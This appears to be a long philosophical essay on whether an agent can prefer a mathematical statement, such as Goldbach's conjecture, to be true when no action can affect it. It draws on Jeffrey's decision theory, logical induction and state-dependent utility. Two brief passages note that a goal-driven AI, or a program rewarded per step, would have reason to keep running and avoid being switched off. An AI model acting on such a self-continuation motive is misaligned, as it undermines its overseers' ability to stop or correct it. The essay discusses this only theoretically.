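# Preferences about mathematical facts that no action can change

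## Wanting a mathematical statement to be true

A preference about a mathematical fact is a preference for some mathematical statement to be true, or for it to be false. People have preferences about other things they cannot influence, such as last night's football result or an election in another country, but we can at least imagine someone influencing those, whereas nobody could ever have influenced whether a given number is prime. Can an agent (a person, an animal, a machine, anything that makes choices) still want such a statement to be true? If so, what about the agent makes this the thing it wants?

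Two hypothetical mathematicians, Vera and Felix, work on Goldbach's conjecture, a statement about even numbers that nobody has proved or refuted. They are equally confident that it is true. They run the same computer searches, give students the same advice and would accept the same bets. But Vera hopes that the conjecture is true, while Felix hopes that it is false. Each hopes for this for its own sake, since no job, prize or theorem of theirs depends on the answer, and neither ever tells anyone about the hope.

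Many people will feel that the difference between Vera and Felix is real but private, though it is harder to say what the difference is. Nothing either of them has done shows it, and nothing either could do would help make the hoped-for answer true. Philosophers of desire, decision theorists and writers on artificial intelligence have worked on related problems, but there seems to be no published work on this exact one, so much of what can be said about it has to be inferred from arguments made for other purposes.

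### Goldbach's conjecture

Goldbach's conjecture (G) is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A prime is a whole number greater than 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. Small cases are easy to check by hand, and *Goldbach's conjecture*, by the mathematician Peter Lynch in The Irish Times, gives the examples 8 = 5 + 3, 16 = 13 + 3 and 36 = 29 + 7. Christian Goldbach wrote to Leonhard Euler about sums of primes in June 1742. Euler replied the same month that he regarded the statement about even numbers as completely certain, although he could not prove it.

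G still had no proof at the start of December 2026. *AI and Number Theory* (Shi, 2026) records a list of open problems that number theorists drew up at a workshop in Pasadena in May 2026. G is Problem 3, in a group that mathematicians generally think is out of reach of current methods. The same group includes the Riemann hypothesis, Problem 17, which had a proof six months later. Papers from November 2026 still treat G as open.

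The evidence for Goldbach's conjecture is nevertheless very strong. According to *A Lock-Free, GPU-Resident Architecture for the Verification of Goldbach's Conjecture* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026), the peer-reviewed record for checking even numbers in sequence is 4 × 10^18. The paper's own program checks every even number up to ten trillion in under an hour on a single graphics card. None of those numbers comes close to failing, since each can be written as the sum of two primes with the smaller at most 3,917.

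Checking cases can never cover all the even numbers, so mathematicians also try to limit how many exceptions there could be. Li and Liu (2026) showed in *Fourth moments of prime exponential sums and exceptional sets* that the number of exceptions up to X grows no faster than roughly the square root of X, so making X a hundred times larger raises the limit only about tenfold. This is still far from a proof that there are no exceptions. Their argument requires a weakened form of the Riemann hypothesis, and OpenAI had proved a strong enough version, as Althöfer, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *The exceptional set of Goldbach numbers among polynomial values*.

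Gou, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Landau's problems through ratios of L-functions*, get closer by assuming the generalised Riemann hypothesis and the Ratios Conjecture, an unproved prediction about averages of certain functions. They derive a formula for the number of ways to write an even number N as a sum of two primes, weighting each way by the logarithms of the primes. The formula's error becomes small relative to the total as N grows, so it would guarantee at least one pair of primes for every sufficiently large even number. A finite range of smaller even numbers would still have to be checked separately.

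If G is false, then some even number is not the sum of two primes, and a finite search through the smaller primes would establish this. A false G is therefore always refutable in principle. Lynch concludes that if the usual axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor refute G, then G is true. So Vera's hope could come true even if no proof from those axioms exists. If Felix's hope came true, a refutation would exist, though the number involved might be too large for any computer to reach.

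### Truth, belief, knowledge, proof and credit

Hoping that G is true is easy to confuse with several other attitudes, most of which give a mathematician plenty to do.

Believing G is the easiest of these to distinguish from wanting G to be true. Philosophers call an agent's degree of confidence in a statement a credence, and measure it from 0 (certain that the statement is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). Vera and Felix might both have a credence of 0.99 in G. Felix, who wants G to be false, would then think that he will very probably be disappointed. Euler's letter shows that he had a credence close to 1 in the statement and could not prove it, but not whether he wanted it to be true.

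Wanting to know whether G is true is also different, because a refutation would satisfy that want as well as a proof would. Wanting to prove G is more demanding than wanting to know, since somebody else's proof would not satisfy it. Wanting credit for settling G concerns what other people think, and they can be wrong. One can distinguish these wants by imagining various futures and asking which of Vera's possible wants each would satisfy.

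| What happens | G to be true | To believe G | To know whether G is true | To prove G herself | Credit for settling G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G is true, nobody ever proves it, and Vera dies undecided | yes | no | no | no | no |
| G is true and a stranger publishes a proof, which Vera checks | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| G is true and Vera finds her own proof a year after the stranger | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
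| G is false, but everyone, Vera included, accepts her faulty proof | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| G is false and Vera publishes a counterexample | no | no | yes | no | yes |

No two columns match. A person who cares only that G is true should prefer a world where G is true and they die without knowing it to one where G is false and they receive a lifetime of honours for a faulty proof. It is strange to imagine acting on that preference, partly because nobody could ever offer Vera the choice. She could choose whether to publish a proof that she suspects is faulty, but not whether G is true.

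The Riemann hypothesis is a real example of how these things can differ. It concerns the zeta function, a formula that Bernhard Riemann connected in 1859 with how prime numbers thin out. The inputs at which the function equals zero determine how far the true count of primes differs from the standard estimate. Riemann's hypothesis is that all of these inputs, apart from a well-understood "trivial" set, lie on a single vertical line in the plane of complex numbers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that he released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of an argument. The next day the organisation that develops Lean and the one that supports its mathematical library certified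 the statement and the proof.

The zeta function was the same before and after the proof. Any zero off the line would already have been there in 1859, and there was none. Someone who had wanted the hypothesis to be true for forty years had what she wanted the whole time, and in November she learned that it was true. The proof changed what people knew and how confident they were. James Maynard of the University of Oxford, for instance, told The New York Times that he was 98 or 99% certain that Alpöge's proof was correct, which is a statement of credence in the sense above. The proof also gave firm support to the many published results that assume the hypothesis.

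Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* observed that mathematicians would know the Riemann hypothesis to be true well before anyone could explain why. Alpöge admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts of the argument that Claude had worked out. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution, but Forshaw (2026) reported in *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* that on 4 December the institute had still not decided whether to pay, because it had written the rules before AI could do such work.

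People were plainly glad the hypothesis was true, and their gladness may show a preference about the fact itself. But they also learned the answer at the same moment, so they may have been glad only because they had wanted to know it. A refutation would have distinguished the two wants, because a zero off the line would have disappointed a mathematician who had wanted the hypothesis to be true but would have been just as satisfying to one who had wanted only to know.

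A goal can be about mathematics and still call for a great deal of action. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) includes calculating the decimal places of pi indefinitely among the simple goals that one could give an artificial intelligence. A machine with this goal cannot change the digits, but it can act to keep the calculation going, which depends on processors, electricity and memory, and on nobody switching the machine off. Wanting G to be true is like wanting the digit in some extremely remote decimal place of pi to be a 7. More hardware might let a machine find out what that digit is, but it would not make a 7 any more likely.

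### What this has to do with intelligence and goals

To prefer that G be true, in the sense used here, is to rank an outcome in which G is true above the same outcome with G false. This already raises a difficulty, since one of those two outcomes is presumably impossible. Decision theorists represent rankings with utilities, which are numbers assigned to outcomes, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent considers better. Suppose that Vera gives the outcome with G true a utility of 1 and the outcome with G false a utility of 0, and that Felix does the reverse. An agent's expected utility is the average of these utilities, each weighted by the agent's credence in that outcome. If Vera and Felix both have a credence of 0.99 in G, her expected utility is 0.99 and his is 0.01. She thinks things are almost certainly as she would like, and he thinks they are almost certainly not as he would like.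 These numbers describe exactly how the two disagree, but they give neither of them a reason to act.

Vera and Felix may have only acted alike so far, and would choose differently in some unusual situation, in which case their preferences are dormant. If they would choose alike in every situation they could ever face, their preferences are inert. A dormant preference is no more mysterious than other dispositions, which are tendencies to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. A thing can have a disposition that never shows, as a glass in a locked cupboard is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Inert preferences are the hard case, because no actual or possible choice would reveal the difference between them.

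The hard case bears on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, a well-known claim about artificial intelligence. It holds that an agent's intelligence places almost no limit on its final goals, which are the things it wants for their own sake. On the face of it, the truth of G could be such a goal, and it is hardly odder than counting sand. But Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. There are no means to the truth of G, so an agent could not use its intelligence to pursue that goal, however intelligent it was.

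Bostrom also allows that motivations may need to be functionally integrated with an agent's decision processes for the agent to have them at all. If this is a requirement and an inert preference cannot meet it, then some goals that can be stated in a sentence could not be held by any agent, at any level of intelligence. If it is not a requirement, the thesis can keep its full scope, but knowing some of the goals it covers would not help an observer predict how the agent will behave. That would be awkward for Bostrom, because one of his reasons for focusing on intelligence is to work out what different kinds of systems would do.

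## What is wanted when the statement is necessarily true or impossible

G is either necessarily true or necessarily false, so one of the two outcomes that Vera and Felix rank is impossible. People often have preferences about things that will never happen, such as a different result in a past football match, but that result could have happened. On a widely used account of belief and desire, either Vera or Felix has no such possibility to want.

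### All worlds against none

The account starts from possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. A proposition, the thing that someone believes or wants to be true, is the set of worlds in which it holds. For example, the proposition that it rained in Oxford yesterday is the set of worlds in which it did. The account works well for propositions like this one, but it has trouble with arithmetic. As Soysal explains in *A Metalinguistic and Computational Approach to the Problem of Mathematical Omniscience*, a mathematical truth presumably holds in every possible world, so all mathematical truths are the same set. Anyone who knows that 2 + 2 = 4 would then know every theorem.

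Nobody seems to have worked out what this implies for wanting, but the consequences are easy to derive. If G is true, wanting G is the same as wanting 2 + 2 to equal 4. If Vera also hopes that some other conjecture is false, and it is in fact true, she wants both the set of all worlds and the set that contains no worlds.

Her ranking does no better. If G is true, the worlds in which Vera lives to ninety and G is true are just the worlds in which she lives to ninety, and there are no worlds in which she lives to ninety and G is false. So Vera prefers living to ninety over an empty set of worlds, and Felix, if he cares about G enough, prefers the empty set over her living to ninety. If G is false, their preferences are swapped. Neither can tell which of these odd preferences is theirs, because that depends on whether G is true.

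The decision theory of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, a form of evidential decision theory, makes the problem exact. Jeffrey gives each proposition A a desirability V(A). To calculate it, one divides the possibilities into cases S₁, S₂ and so on that do not overlap and leave nothing out, and takes an average:

V(A) = Σ P(Sᵢ | A) × V(A and Sᵢ), provided that P(A) > 0

Here P(Sᵢ | A) is the agent's credence in the case Sᵢ, supposing A is true. If an outdoor concert would be worth 10 in dry weather and 0 in rain, and the agent gives rain a 20% chance if the concert goes ahead, then the desirability of holding the concert is 8. P(A) must be above zero because P(Sᵢ | A) is the probability of A and Sᵢ together divided by the probability of A. When A has probability zero, this is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

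*Desire Beyond Belief* (Hájek and Pettit 2004) includes the empty set, which has probability zero, among the propositions in its statement of the theory. If G is true, "G is false" is the empty set, so its desirability is undefined, even before anyone has proved G. The theory also can't represent Vera's credence of 0.99 in G, because G is then the set of all worlds, which has probability 1.

This argument does not rely on the fact that nobody can influence G. Hájek and Pettit distinguish how desirable a state of affairs is from how choice-worthy it is to perform an act that might bring it about. They remark that winning a million dollars is highly desirable even for someone who cannot bring it about. The formula gives values to last night's football result, which nobody can change either, but it fails for G because one side of the comparison has probability zero.

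### Wanting a sentence to be true

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker still treated propositions as sets of worlds, but proposed that mathematical attitudes are about sentences. In Soysal's example, Ola does not know that 5,801 is prime. According to Stalnaker, Ola does not know that the sentence "5,801 is prime" expresses the one necessary truth. That fact could have been otherwise, because the words could have meant something else. Vera would then want the sentence "every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes" to express a truth, and Felix would want it to express a falsehood. The sentence expresses a truth in some worlds and a falsehood in others, so Jeffrey's formula applies again.

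The proposal was designed for knowledge and belief, and it looks worse for desire. If English speakers started to use "prime" for every odd number, the sentence about even numbers would certainly be true, since 4 = 1 + 3, 6 = 1 + 5 and so on. Vera could campaign for the new usage. If she succeeded, she would have what she wants according to the proposal, but she would not care. A defender can answer that she wants the sentence to be true with its present meaning. But with that meaning the sentence is true in every world or in none, so the original problem returns.

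Another objection, from the logician Alonzo Church, is that theories of this general kind make a belief concern the words of a particular language, which becomes noticeable when the belief is translated. Nuffer (2009), in *Stalnaker on Mathematical Information*, argues that a version of this objection applies to Stalnaker's account and that Stalnaker's attempt to avoid it fails. On that account, a German mathematician who hopes that G is true would be hoping for something about a German sentence, so she and Vera would have different hopes, although they seem to have the same one.

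The proposal has a problem even for belief. Suppose Ola knows that each axiom of arithmetic expresses a truth and that whatever follows from the axioms does too. If a theorem follows from them, it does so necessarily, so on this account she already knows that it follows. Her knowledge then entails that the theorem's sentence expresses a truth, and on the usual model people know whatever their knowledge entails. The proposal therefore still implies that Ola knows every theorem. Stalnaker replies that people keep their beliefs in separate compartments. Someone stuck on a crossword may be unable to think of "dreamt" as a six-letter word ending in "mt", yet would say yes at once if asked whether it is one. Soysal finds this implausible as a general answer, because Ola could write all the axioms on one sheet of paper and still not see what follows.

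Soysal's own fix is to require an ability to compute. To know that a sentence expresses a truth, a person must have the information and an algorithm that reliably answers "true" when someone asks, within some limit on time and effort. This explains well why Vera does not know whether G is true even if the axioms settle it, but what she wants is still a fact about a sentence.

### Finer propositions and impossible worlds

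One can instead give up the idea that propositions are sets of possible worlds. On structured accounts, a proposition has parts that correspond to the parts of a sentence. Evenness and primality are parts of G but not of 2 + 2 = 4, so these are different propositions and Vera can want one without the other. Soysal points out that such accounts often distinguish too many propositions, since sentences that intuitively mean the same thing can differ in structure. Vera might then have two preferences, one that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes and another that no even number above 2 fails to be the sum of two primes.

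Yablo (2026) argues in *Fine-Grained Evidence* that two statements true in the same worlds may call for different changes in credence if different things make them true. Something similar seems right for desire. Vera cares how the primes are spread out, and their spread has nothing to do with what makes 2 + 2 equal 4.

Finer propositions represent what Vera wants, but they do not by themselves give Jeffrey's formula anything to average. "G is false" and "2 + 2 = 5" may be different propositions and still both have probability zero. Giving "G is false" a positive probability requires situations in which it holds, whether or not they are really possible.

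Ian Hacking suggested in 1967 how to choose the worlds, and Pettigrew (2020) develops the idea in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*. A world is personally possible for someone if nothing they have observed, worked out or otherwise learned has yet ruled it out. Some personally possible worlds are logically impossible. Pettigrew's example is a world in which the axioms of arithmetic hold but there are only finitely many primes, which is personally possible for anyone who has not reasoned far enough to rule it out. Learning a proof removes some of the personally possible worlds, just as seeing a goat in front of you removes those in which there is no goat there.

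The case for counting these worlds comes from betting. Someone with a credence of 0.01 that G is false should be willing to pay half a cent for a ticket that pays a dollar if G is false. If G is true, the buyer loses money in every logically possible world, so by a traditional argument the buyer is irrational. Pettigrew replies that a guaranteed loss shows irrationality only if the buyer could recognise, given what they know, that the loss is guaranteed, which nobody can currently do for G.

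Preferences about impossible worlds are strange, however. Suppose again that G is true, and consider a world in which a particular even number N is an exception to it. Since N is in fact the sum of two primes, in that world either those primes do not add up to N or one of them is not prime, so a finite calculation comes out wrong. Felix hopes that G is false, but presumably he does not hope for calculations to come out wrong. The alternative is a world in which some even number is an exception although no particular number is, and this is hardly what he had in mind either.

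Felix does not know any of this about N, and I think that is enough to rescue his preference. He can consider a world in which every past computer search gave the result it actually gave, but some number far above 4 × 10^18, the current limit of checking, is an exception. He has no reason to think that this description contains a mistake. Pettigrew's theory requires only that each statement be either true or false in each world, and leaves open what such worlds are. Pettigrew is writing about credence, so assigning utilities to these worlds goes a small step beyond his theory.

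### Credences in unproved statements

A theory of uncertainty about mathematics should also specify which credences are reasonable. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) uses the 87,653rd digit of pi to show why ordinary probability theory cannot do this. If that digit is a 7, the statement that it is a 7 follows from every other statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. A statement must be at least as probable as anything it follows from, so a perfectly rational agent would have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Uncertainty about such a digit is called logical uncertainty, and an agent can reduce it just by thinking.

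Garrabrant and colleagues model a reasoner's credences as prices in a market. Each mathematical sentence has a share that is worth a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the share's price is the reasoner's credence in the sentence. In one of their illustrations, a share in G costs 98 cents. A slow process publishes theorems day by day, while traders look for mistakes in the prices. If "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy one share a day and make 50 cents on each once the theorem was published. A logical inductor is a series of prices that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can exploit to make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can generate such prices.

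*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that a market that paid only when someone produced a proof would price G's provability, and G could be true without being provable. Garrabrant and colleagues instead value a trader's shares in every "world" that the theorems published so far have not excluded, where a world is an assignment of true or false to all sentences. Suppose that "A or B" is a theorem but neither A nor B is provable. A trader who buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents has spent 5 dollars on shares worth at least 10 dollars in every remaining world. So market pressure can correct the prices of sentences that nobody will ever prove.

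The same method gives Vera and Felix expected utilities. Garrabrant and colleagues define expected values for quantities such as "1 if the twin prime conjecture is true, 0 otherwise", and show that the expected value of such a quantity comes to match the credence in the sentence. Vera's utility has this form, with G in place of the twin prime conjecture.

These guarantees concern the long run. One could set every price to zero on the 23rd day and the series would still count as a logical inductor, so the theory does not determine what credence in G is reasonable today. The program is also far too slow to use. But it shows that one can be uncertain about G in an orderly way, and Vera's preference needs only this to be coherent. The theory takes her utility as given, and does not explain what about her makes it 1 when G is true rather than when G is false.

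### Wanting pi to be rational

The philosopher Mark Schroeder has used the example of someone who wants pi to be rational. A rational number can be written as a fraction of two whole numbers, and mathematicians have known since the eighteenth century that pi cannot be written this way. Unlike G, this question is settled, and the person in the example knows the answer.

Most of the repairs now fail. The person has no personally possible worlds left in which pi is rational. Structured propositions still give the wish a content, but its probability is zero. The probability a logical inductor assigns to "pi is rational" falls to zero in the limit, and Garrabrant and colleagues then stipulate that every sentence has a conditional probability of 1 given "pi is rational". This is convenient for their theorems but useless in Jeffrey's formula, because two mutually exclusive cases would both get a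 weight of 1. Stalnaker's proposal supplies worlds in which "pi is rational" means something else, but the person is not wishing for a change in the meaning of "rational".

It is also unclear what a world with a rational pi would be like. Garrabrant and colleagues discuss a similar case. A mathematician asked in 1993 what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false would have mentioned non-modular elliptic curves. After the theorem was proved, the logically correct answer was that everything would follow, since a contradiction implies every statement. The first answer seems more sensible, but Garrabrant and colleagues have no guarantee that a logical inductor would give answers like it, and they list the problem as open.

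Some wishes of this sort are easy to reinterpret. A child who wishes that pi were exactly 22/7 probably wants easier homework, which is possible. If someone wants pi to be rational for its own sake, there is no such substitute. One can still say that they rank a rational pi above an irrational one, but one can't use probabilities to support that ranking.

### After the proof

A proof of G would turn Felix's preference into one like the wish about pi. It would also have an odd effect on Vera's preference under Jeffrey's theory, which treats desirability as the value of news. A tautology is no news to anyone, so its desirability is fixed, by convention at zero. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) derives from this that the desirability of any proposition moves towards zero as the agent becomes certain of it. Jeffrey concluded that "one who believes that a proposition is true cannot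 desire that it be true". Socrates makes a similar claim in Plato's *Symposium*, that people desire only what they do not have.

Suppose Vera and Felix have the same utilities of 1 and 0 as before, and both have credence p in G. If we shift the scale so that a tautology has desirability 0, Vera's desirability is 1 − p for G and −p for its falsity. Felix's is −(1 − p) for G and p for its falsity.

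| Credence in G | Vera, G true | Vera, G false | Felix, G true | Felix, G false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.99 | −0.01 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0 | undefined | 0 | undefined |

As the evidence for G grows, the news that it is true becomes almost worthless to Vera, while the news that it is false becomes worse. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* gives the everyday parallel of someone who is nearly certain to survive the day. News that they will survive would hardly excite them, but news that they won't would be devastating. Vera's two numbers differ by 1 in both of the first two rows, so her preference is as strong at 0.99 as at 0.5. At certainty, though, her numbers are identical to Felix's, so the theory no longer distinguishes the person who got what she wanted from the person who did not.

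I think this is a limitation of measuring desire by news, not a sign that the proof would make Vera and Felix alike. Felix would be disappointed, and disappointment involves comparing how things are with how one wanted them to be. If a referee then found a gap in the proof, Felix would start hoping again without acquiring a new preference. It seems most natural to say that the proof removed the probability of what he wanted but didn't change his ranking. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* partly allows for this, since an ordering of worlds from better to worse can stay fixed while desirabilities change. But it ties desirability to that ordering only for worlds with a probability above zero, so it doesn't support a ranking of worlds that the agent has ruled out.

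The last row of the table may never apply to human mathematicians. James Maynard was not quite certain even of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and both desirabilities exist at any credence below 1. An ideal agent has no such uncertainty. Pettigrew accepts that an agent with no limits on computation or memory should be logically omniscient, meaning certain of every logical truth and of whatever follows from what it is certain of.

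Whether such an agent could prefer G in Jeffrey's sense depends on whether the axioms of arithmetic settle G. If G is provable, or is false and so refuted by a counterexample, the agent knows it. But if G is true and the axioms do not prove it, an agent that is certain only of the axioms and their consequences can remain unsure. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's credence in a sentence that is neither provable nor refutable converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. The worlds where G is false, which this agent cannot rule out, satisfy the axioms but contain extra "numbers" beyond all the ordinary ones, and the exceptions to G are among these extras. Felix was hoping for an exception among the ordinary numbers. An agent that knew every truth about the ordinary numbers would have no uncertainty about G, and could prefer G only by ranking it above something it was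 certain was impossible.

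## Why choices cannot reveal a preference about a fact they do not affect

Whether Vera's and Felix's preferences about G are inert or only dormant depends on whether any situation could make the two choose differently.

### Dormant and inert preferences

The same test works for any agent with a preference about some fact. It compares that agent with a second one that has the same credences and the same other preferences, but lacks this preference or has the opposite one. If the two agents would make the same choices in every situation they could face, the preference is inert.

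Suppose Vera also hopes that a storm on a planet around another star is dying down. She will never affect that planet, but an inhabitant or a machine there could perhaps change its weather. Her hope is dormant, in that she would switch on a device for calming storms if she were there and had one.

Preferences about the past are harder to classify as dormant or inert. In *Future-Bias and Practical Reason*, Dougherty (2015) mentions his preference that the First World War had not happened. He concludes from such examples that a preference is not just a disposition to choose, since nobody can now choose anything about the war. But some people could in 1914, and a person with Dougherty's preference and enough power that summer would have acted on it. It is unclear whether someone born decades later "could" have been in that position, so the classification depends on how broadly one reads "could".

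A generous reading makes no difference for G, because nobody could ever have influenced it. Vera can still face choices that involve G, such as whether to search for counterexamples or accept a bet, and one of these might conceivably reveal her preference.

### Adding the same amount to every act

Suppose Vera has to choose between two acts, A and B, which are worth 10 and 7 to her and have nothing to do with mathematics. The truth of G is worth a further 1,000, and her credence in G is 0.99. Her expected utilities are:

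A: 10 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 1,000

B: 7 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 997

Vera and Felix both think G is 99% likely to be true. Vera gets an extra 1,000 units of utility if G is true, whichever option she chooses. Her expected utility is 1,000 for A and 997 for the alternative, so she chooses A by a margin of 3. Felix gets the extra 1,000 if G is false, so his totals are 20 and 17, and he also chooses A by a margin of 3. Someone with no preference about G would compare 10 with 7 and make the same choice. The extra utility from G makes up 99% of Vera's expected utility for A but has no effect on her choice.

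The same holds for any number of acts and for any fact that satisfies act-independence, the condition that the fact's probability is the same whichever act the agent chooses. Let a state s be a full description of the facts outside the agent's control, P(s) the agent's credence in that state, and u(a, s) the utility of doing act a in it. The expected utility of the act is

EU(a) = Σ P(s) × u(a, s)

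Now add to the utility any function f(s) that depends on the state alone:

EU′(a) = Σ P(s) × [u(a, s) + f(s)] = EU(a) + Σ P(s) × f(s)

The act a does not appear in the last sum, so the sum is the same number for every act. Adding it changes every expected utility by the same amount, so the ranking of the acts and the differences between them stay the same. For Vera, f(s) is 1,000 in states where G is true and 0 in the others, and for Felix it is the reverse. The function can also take a different value in every state, so the result covers more specific preferences, such as wanting G to have exactly three exceptions.

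The proof requires act-independence and a finite last sum. Act-independence lets us write P(s) without mentioning the act. If the credence in a state varied with the act, the last sum would vary too. This may happen for an agent that is a computer program, because what a program will choose can itself be a mathematical fact. If an agent gave the truth of G infinite value, it would assign infinite expected utility to both A and B, and the theory would no longer rank A above B.

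Choices often come in series, with new information arriving along the way. Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, prove a matching result for programs that learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Suppose the reward is the sum of two parts, one of which depends only on things the program cannot influence. Then any policy (a rule for what to do in each state) that is best for the other part is also best for the total. In one of their examples, a program manages a mobile phone network and loses reward for every customer with a slow connection. Much of that reward depends on the number of customers and on atmospheric conditions, which the program does not control.

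Their aim is to help programs learn faster. Rewards outside a program's control add noise, so engineers can often speed up learning by removing them. A fixed reward for the truth of G would add no noise, because G never varies. Their proof assumes a fixed number of steps. If a program received 1,000 for the truth of G at every step and could prolong its own run, it would have a reason to keep running, but its total reward would then depend on what it did.

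Vera's preference about G also gives her no reason to investigate G or to avoid investigating it, unless she cares how the news would feel. Suppose a search would settle the question, and she is 99% confident that it would show G to be true. Before the search, the truth of G contributes 990 to her expected utility. If she runs the search, she has a 99% chance of learning that the contribution is 1,000 and a 1% chance of learning that it is 0, which still averages 990.

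The problem also arises in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's reward from its behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) reports a theorem that Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 about agents whose choices are partly random but favour better acts. However much data is available, behaviour determines such an agent's reward only up to an added term of the form Φ(s) − β × E[Φ(s′)]. Here Φ is any function of the state, s′ is the next state, E is the expected value, and β is the factor by which the agent discounts rewards one step later. A fixed bonus for G is a term of this kind. If β is 0.9, setting Φ to 10,000 wherever G is true gives a bonus of 1,000 at every step, since 10,000 − 0.9 × 10,000 = 1,000.

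### Betting against G

People who cannot prevent a bad outcome often insure against it. If Vera dreads G being false, she might bet against G so that she would at least have some money if it were false. The bet would not affect G, yet it seems to show that she wants G to be true.

Suppose her utility is √(wealth) if G is false and √(wealth + 300) if G is true, as if the truth of G were worth a gift of 300 dollars. She has 100 dollars and her credence in G is 0.5. If she does not bet, her expected utility is ½√400 + ½√100 = 15. Someone who can reliably settle the question offers her an even bet of 50 dollars against G. If she accepts, she will have 50 dollars if G is true and 150 if it is false, so her expected utility is ½√350 + ½√150, or about 15.48. She takes the bet. A person who values money the same way but has no interest in G would refuse it, because it would lower their expected utility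 from 10 to about 9.66.

This looks like a choice that exposes a preference about G. But subtracting a fixed amount from Vera's utility whenever G is true changes the preference without changing the choice:

| Subtracted if G is true | Utility if G is true, no bet | Utility if G is false, no bet | Expected utility, no bet | Expected utility, bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 10 | 15 | 15.48 |
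| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10.48 |
| 20 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 5.48 |

In the second row, an agent with 100 dollars does not care whether G is true. In the third, the agent wants G to be false at any level of wealth, because an extra 300 dollars never raises the square root by more than about 17.3. All three agents gain 0.48 from the bet and take it. The amount subtracted depends only on the state, so by the proof above the three would also agree about every other bet.

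The bet does show that an extra dollar is worth more to Vera if G is false. At 100 dollars it is worth about twice as much. To infer that she prefers G to be true, an observer has to assume that money matters more when things have gone badly. Often it does, but Felix might bet against G to pay for an expensive party celebrating that G is false.

We also can't infer Vera's credence in G from the bet. A person who doesn't care whether G is true, but has the same square-root utility for money, would take it if their credence in G were below about 0.43.

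### State-dependent utility

Economists call utility state-dependent when the value of an outcome depends on which state the agent is in. They have studied it mainly because it makes it harder to infer people's beliefs from their bets. Baccelli (2019) explains in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* that bets depend only on the products of credences and utilities, so one can change the credences and adjust the utilities to leave the bets the same.

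An observer could attribute to Vera a credence of 0.8 in G instead of 0.5, and compensate by multiplying her utilities by 0.625 where G is true and by 2.5 where it is false. Every bet keeps the same expected utility. But with 100 dollars and no bet, her utility is now 12.5 if G is true and 25 if it is false. The same betting record now seems to belong to someone who thinks G is probably true and hopes it is false.

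Baccelli's *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (2015) discusses a well-known example in which Mr Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. A decision theorist offers him bets to find out how likely he thinks it is to succeed. He thinks the chances are even, but if she died he would be too devastated to care about any amount of money, so he gains nothing by betting on her death. Using the standard method, which comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, we would infer that he gives her death a probability of zero. If her death would only halve his enjoyment of money, he would bet like someone who puts her chance of survival at two-thirds.

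Mr Smith cares about the operation more than anything else, yet his bets do not even show which result he wants. A husband who would be so delighted to be rid of his wife that he stopped caring about money would bet exactly the same way. Baccelli adds that the analysis would be the same if the operation were already over and Mr Smith were waiting to hear the result.

*An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences* (Karni and Schmeidler, 1980) states the general result that matches the invariance proof. Suppose we know an agent's choices among all possible acts, where an act assigns a prize, or a lottery over prizes, to each state. These choices determine the agent's utilities, already multiplied by the credences, except that we can multiply them all by the same positive number and add a number d(s) that may be different in each state. In the notation used above, d(s) is P(s)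 × f(s). The theorem also states the converse, which the invariance proof did not show, that any two sets of weighted utilities that fit all the choices differ only in these two ways.

Karni and Schmeidler remove the freedom to add d(s) by introducing a second kind of preference, between combinations of a prize and a state. A football fan might compare watching a match in the stadium in the rain with watching it at home while the sun shines. If the agent has consistent preferences among all such combinations and lotteries over them, any number we add must be the same in every state, so the ranking of states is determinate. They admit that it is hard to imagine anyone actually facing such a choice. Vera could say whether she would rather have 50 dollars with G true or 100 dollars with G false, but she would be reporting a preference, not making a choice. Baccelli argues that any complete solution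 to the problem has to count preferences that go beyond choices in this way.

Having the agent imagine different credences is not enough by itself to reveal the preference. Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, use the agent's preferences among acts under a hypothetical probability distribution. If that distribution is the same for every act, the invariance proof still applies, and these preferences do not reveal how the agent ranks the states. Karni and Mongin (2000), in *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices*, found that the method does not even guarantee a unique set of probabilities for the agent's beliefs, whereas a developed version of Karni and Schmeidler's method does.

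The economist Jacques Drèze had found another solution in the late 1950s, which is to look at agents who can influence the state. In Drèze (1987), *Espérance morale avec risque moral*, an archer has a real chance of winning an Olympic event. A prize of 100,000 dollars for losing might tempt him to miss on purpose. Suppose he has an even chance of winning if he tries and no chance if he aims to miss. If he would receive 1,000 dollars for losing and he tries anyway, he must prefer winning without the money to losing with it. His choice therefore reveals a preference between two states. The invariance proof does not apply to him, because any extra value he puts on winning raises the expected utility of trying but not of missing.

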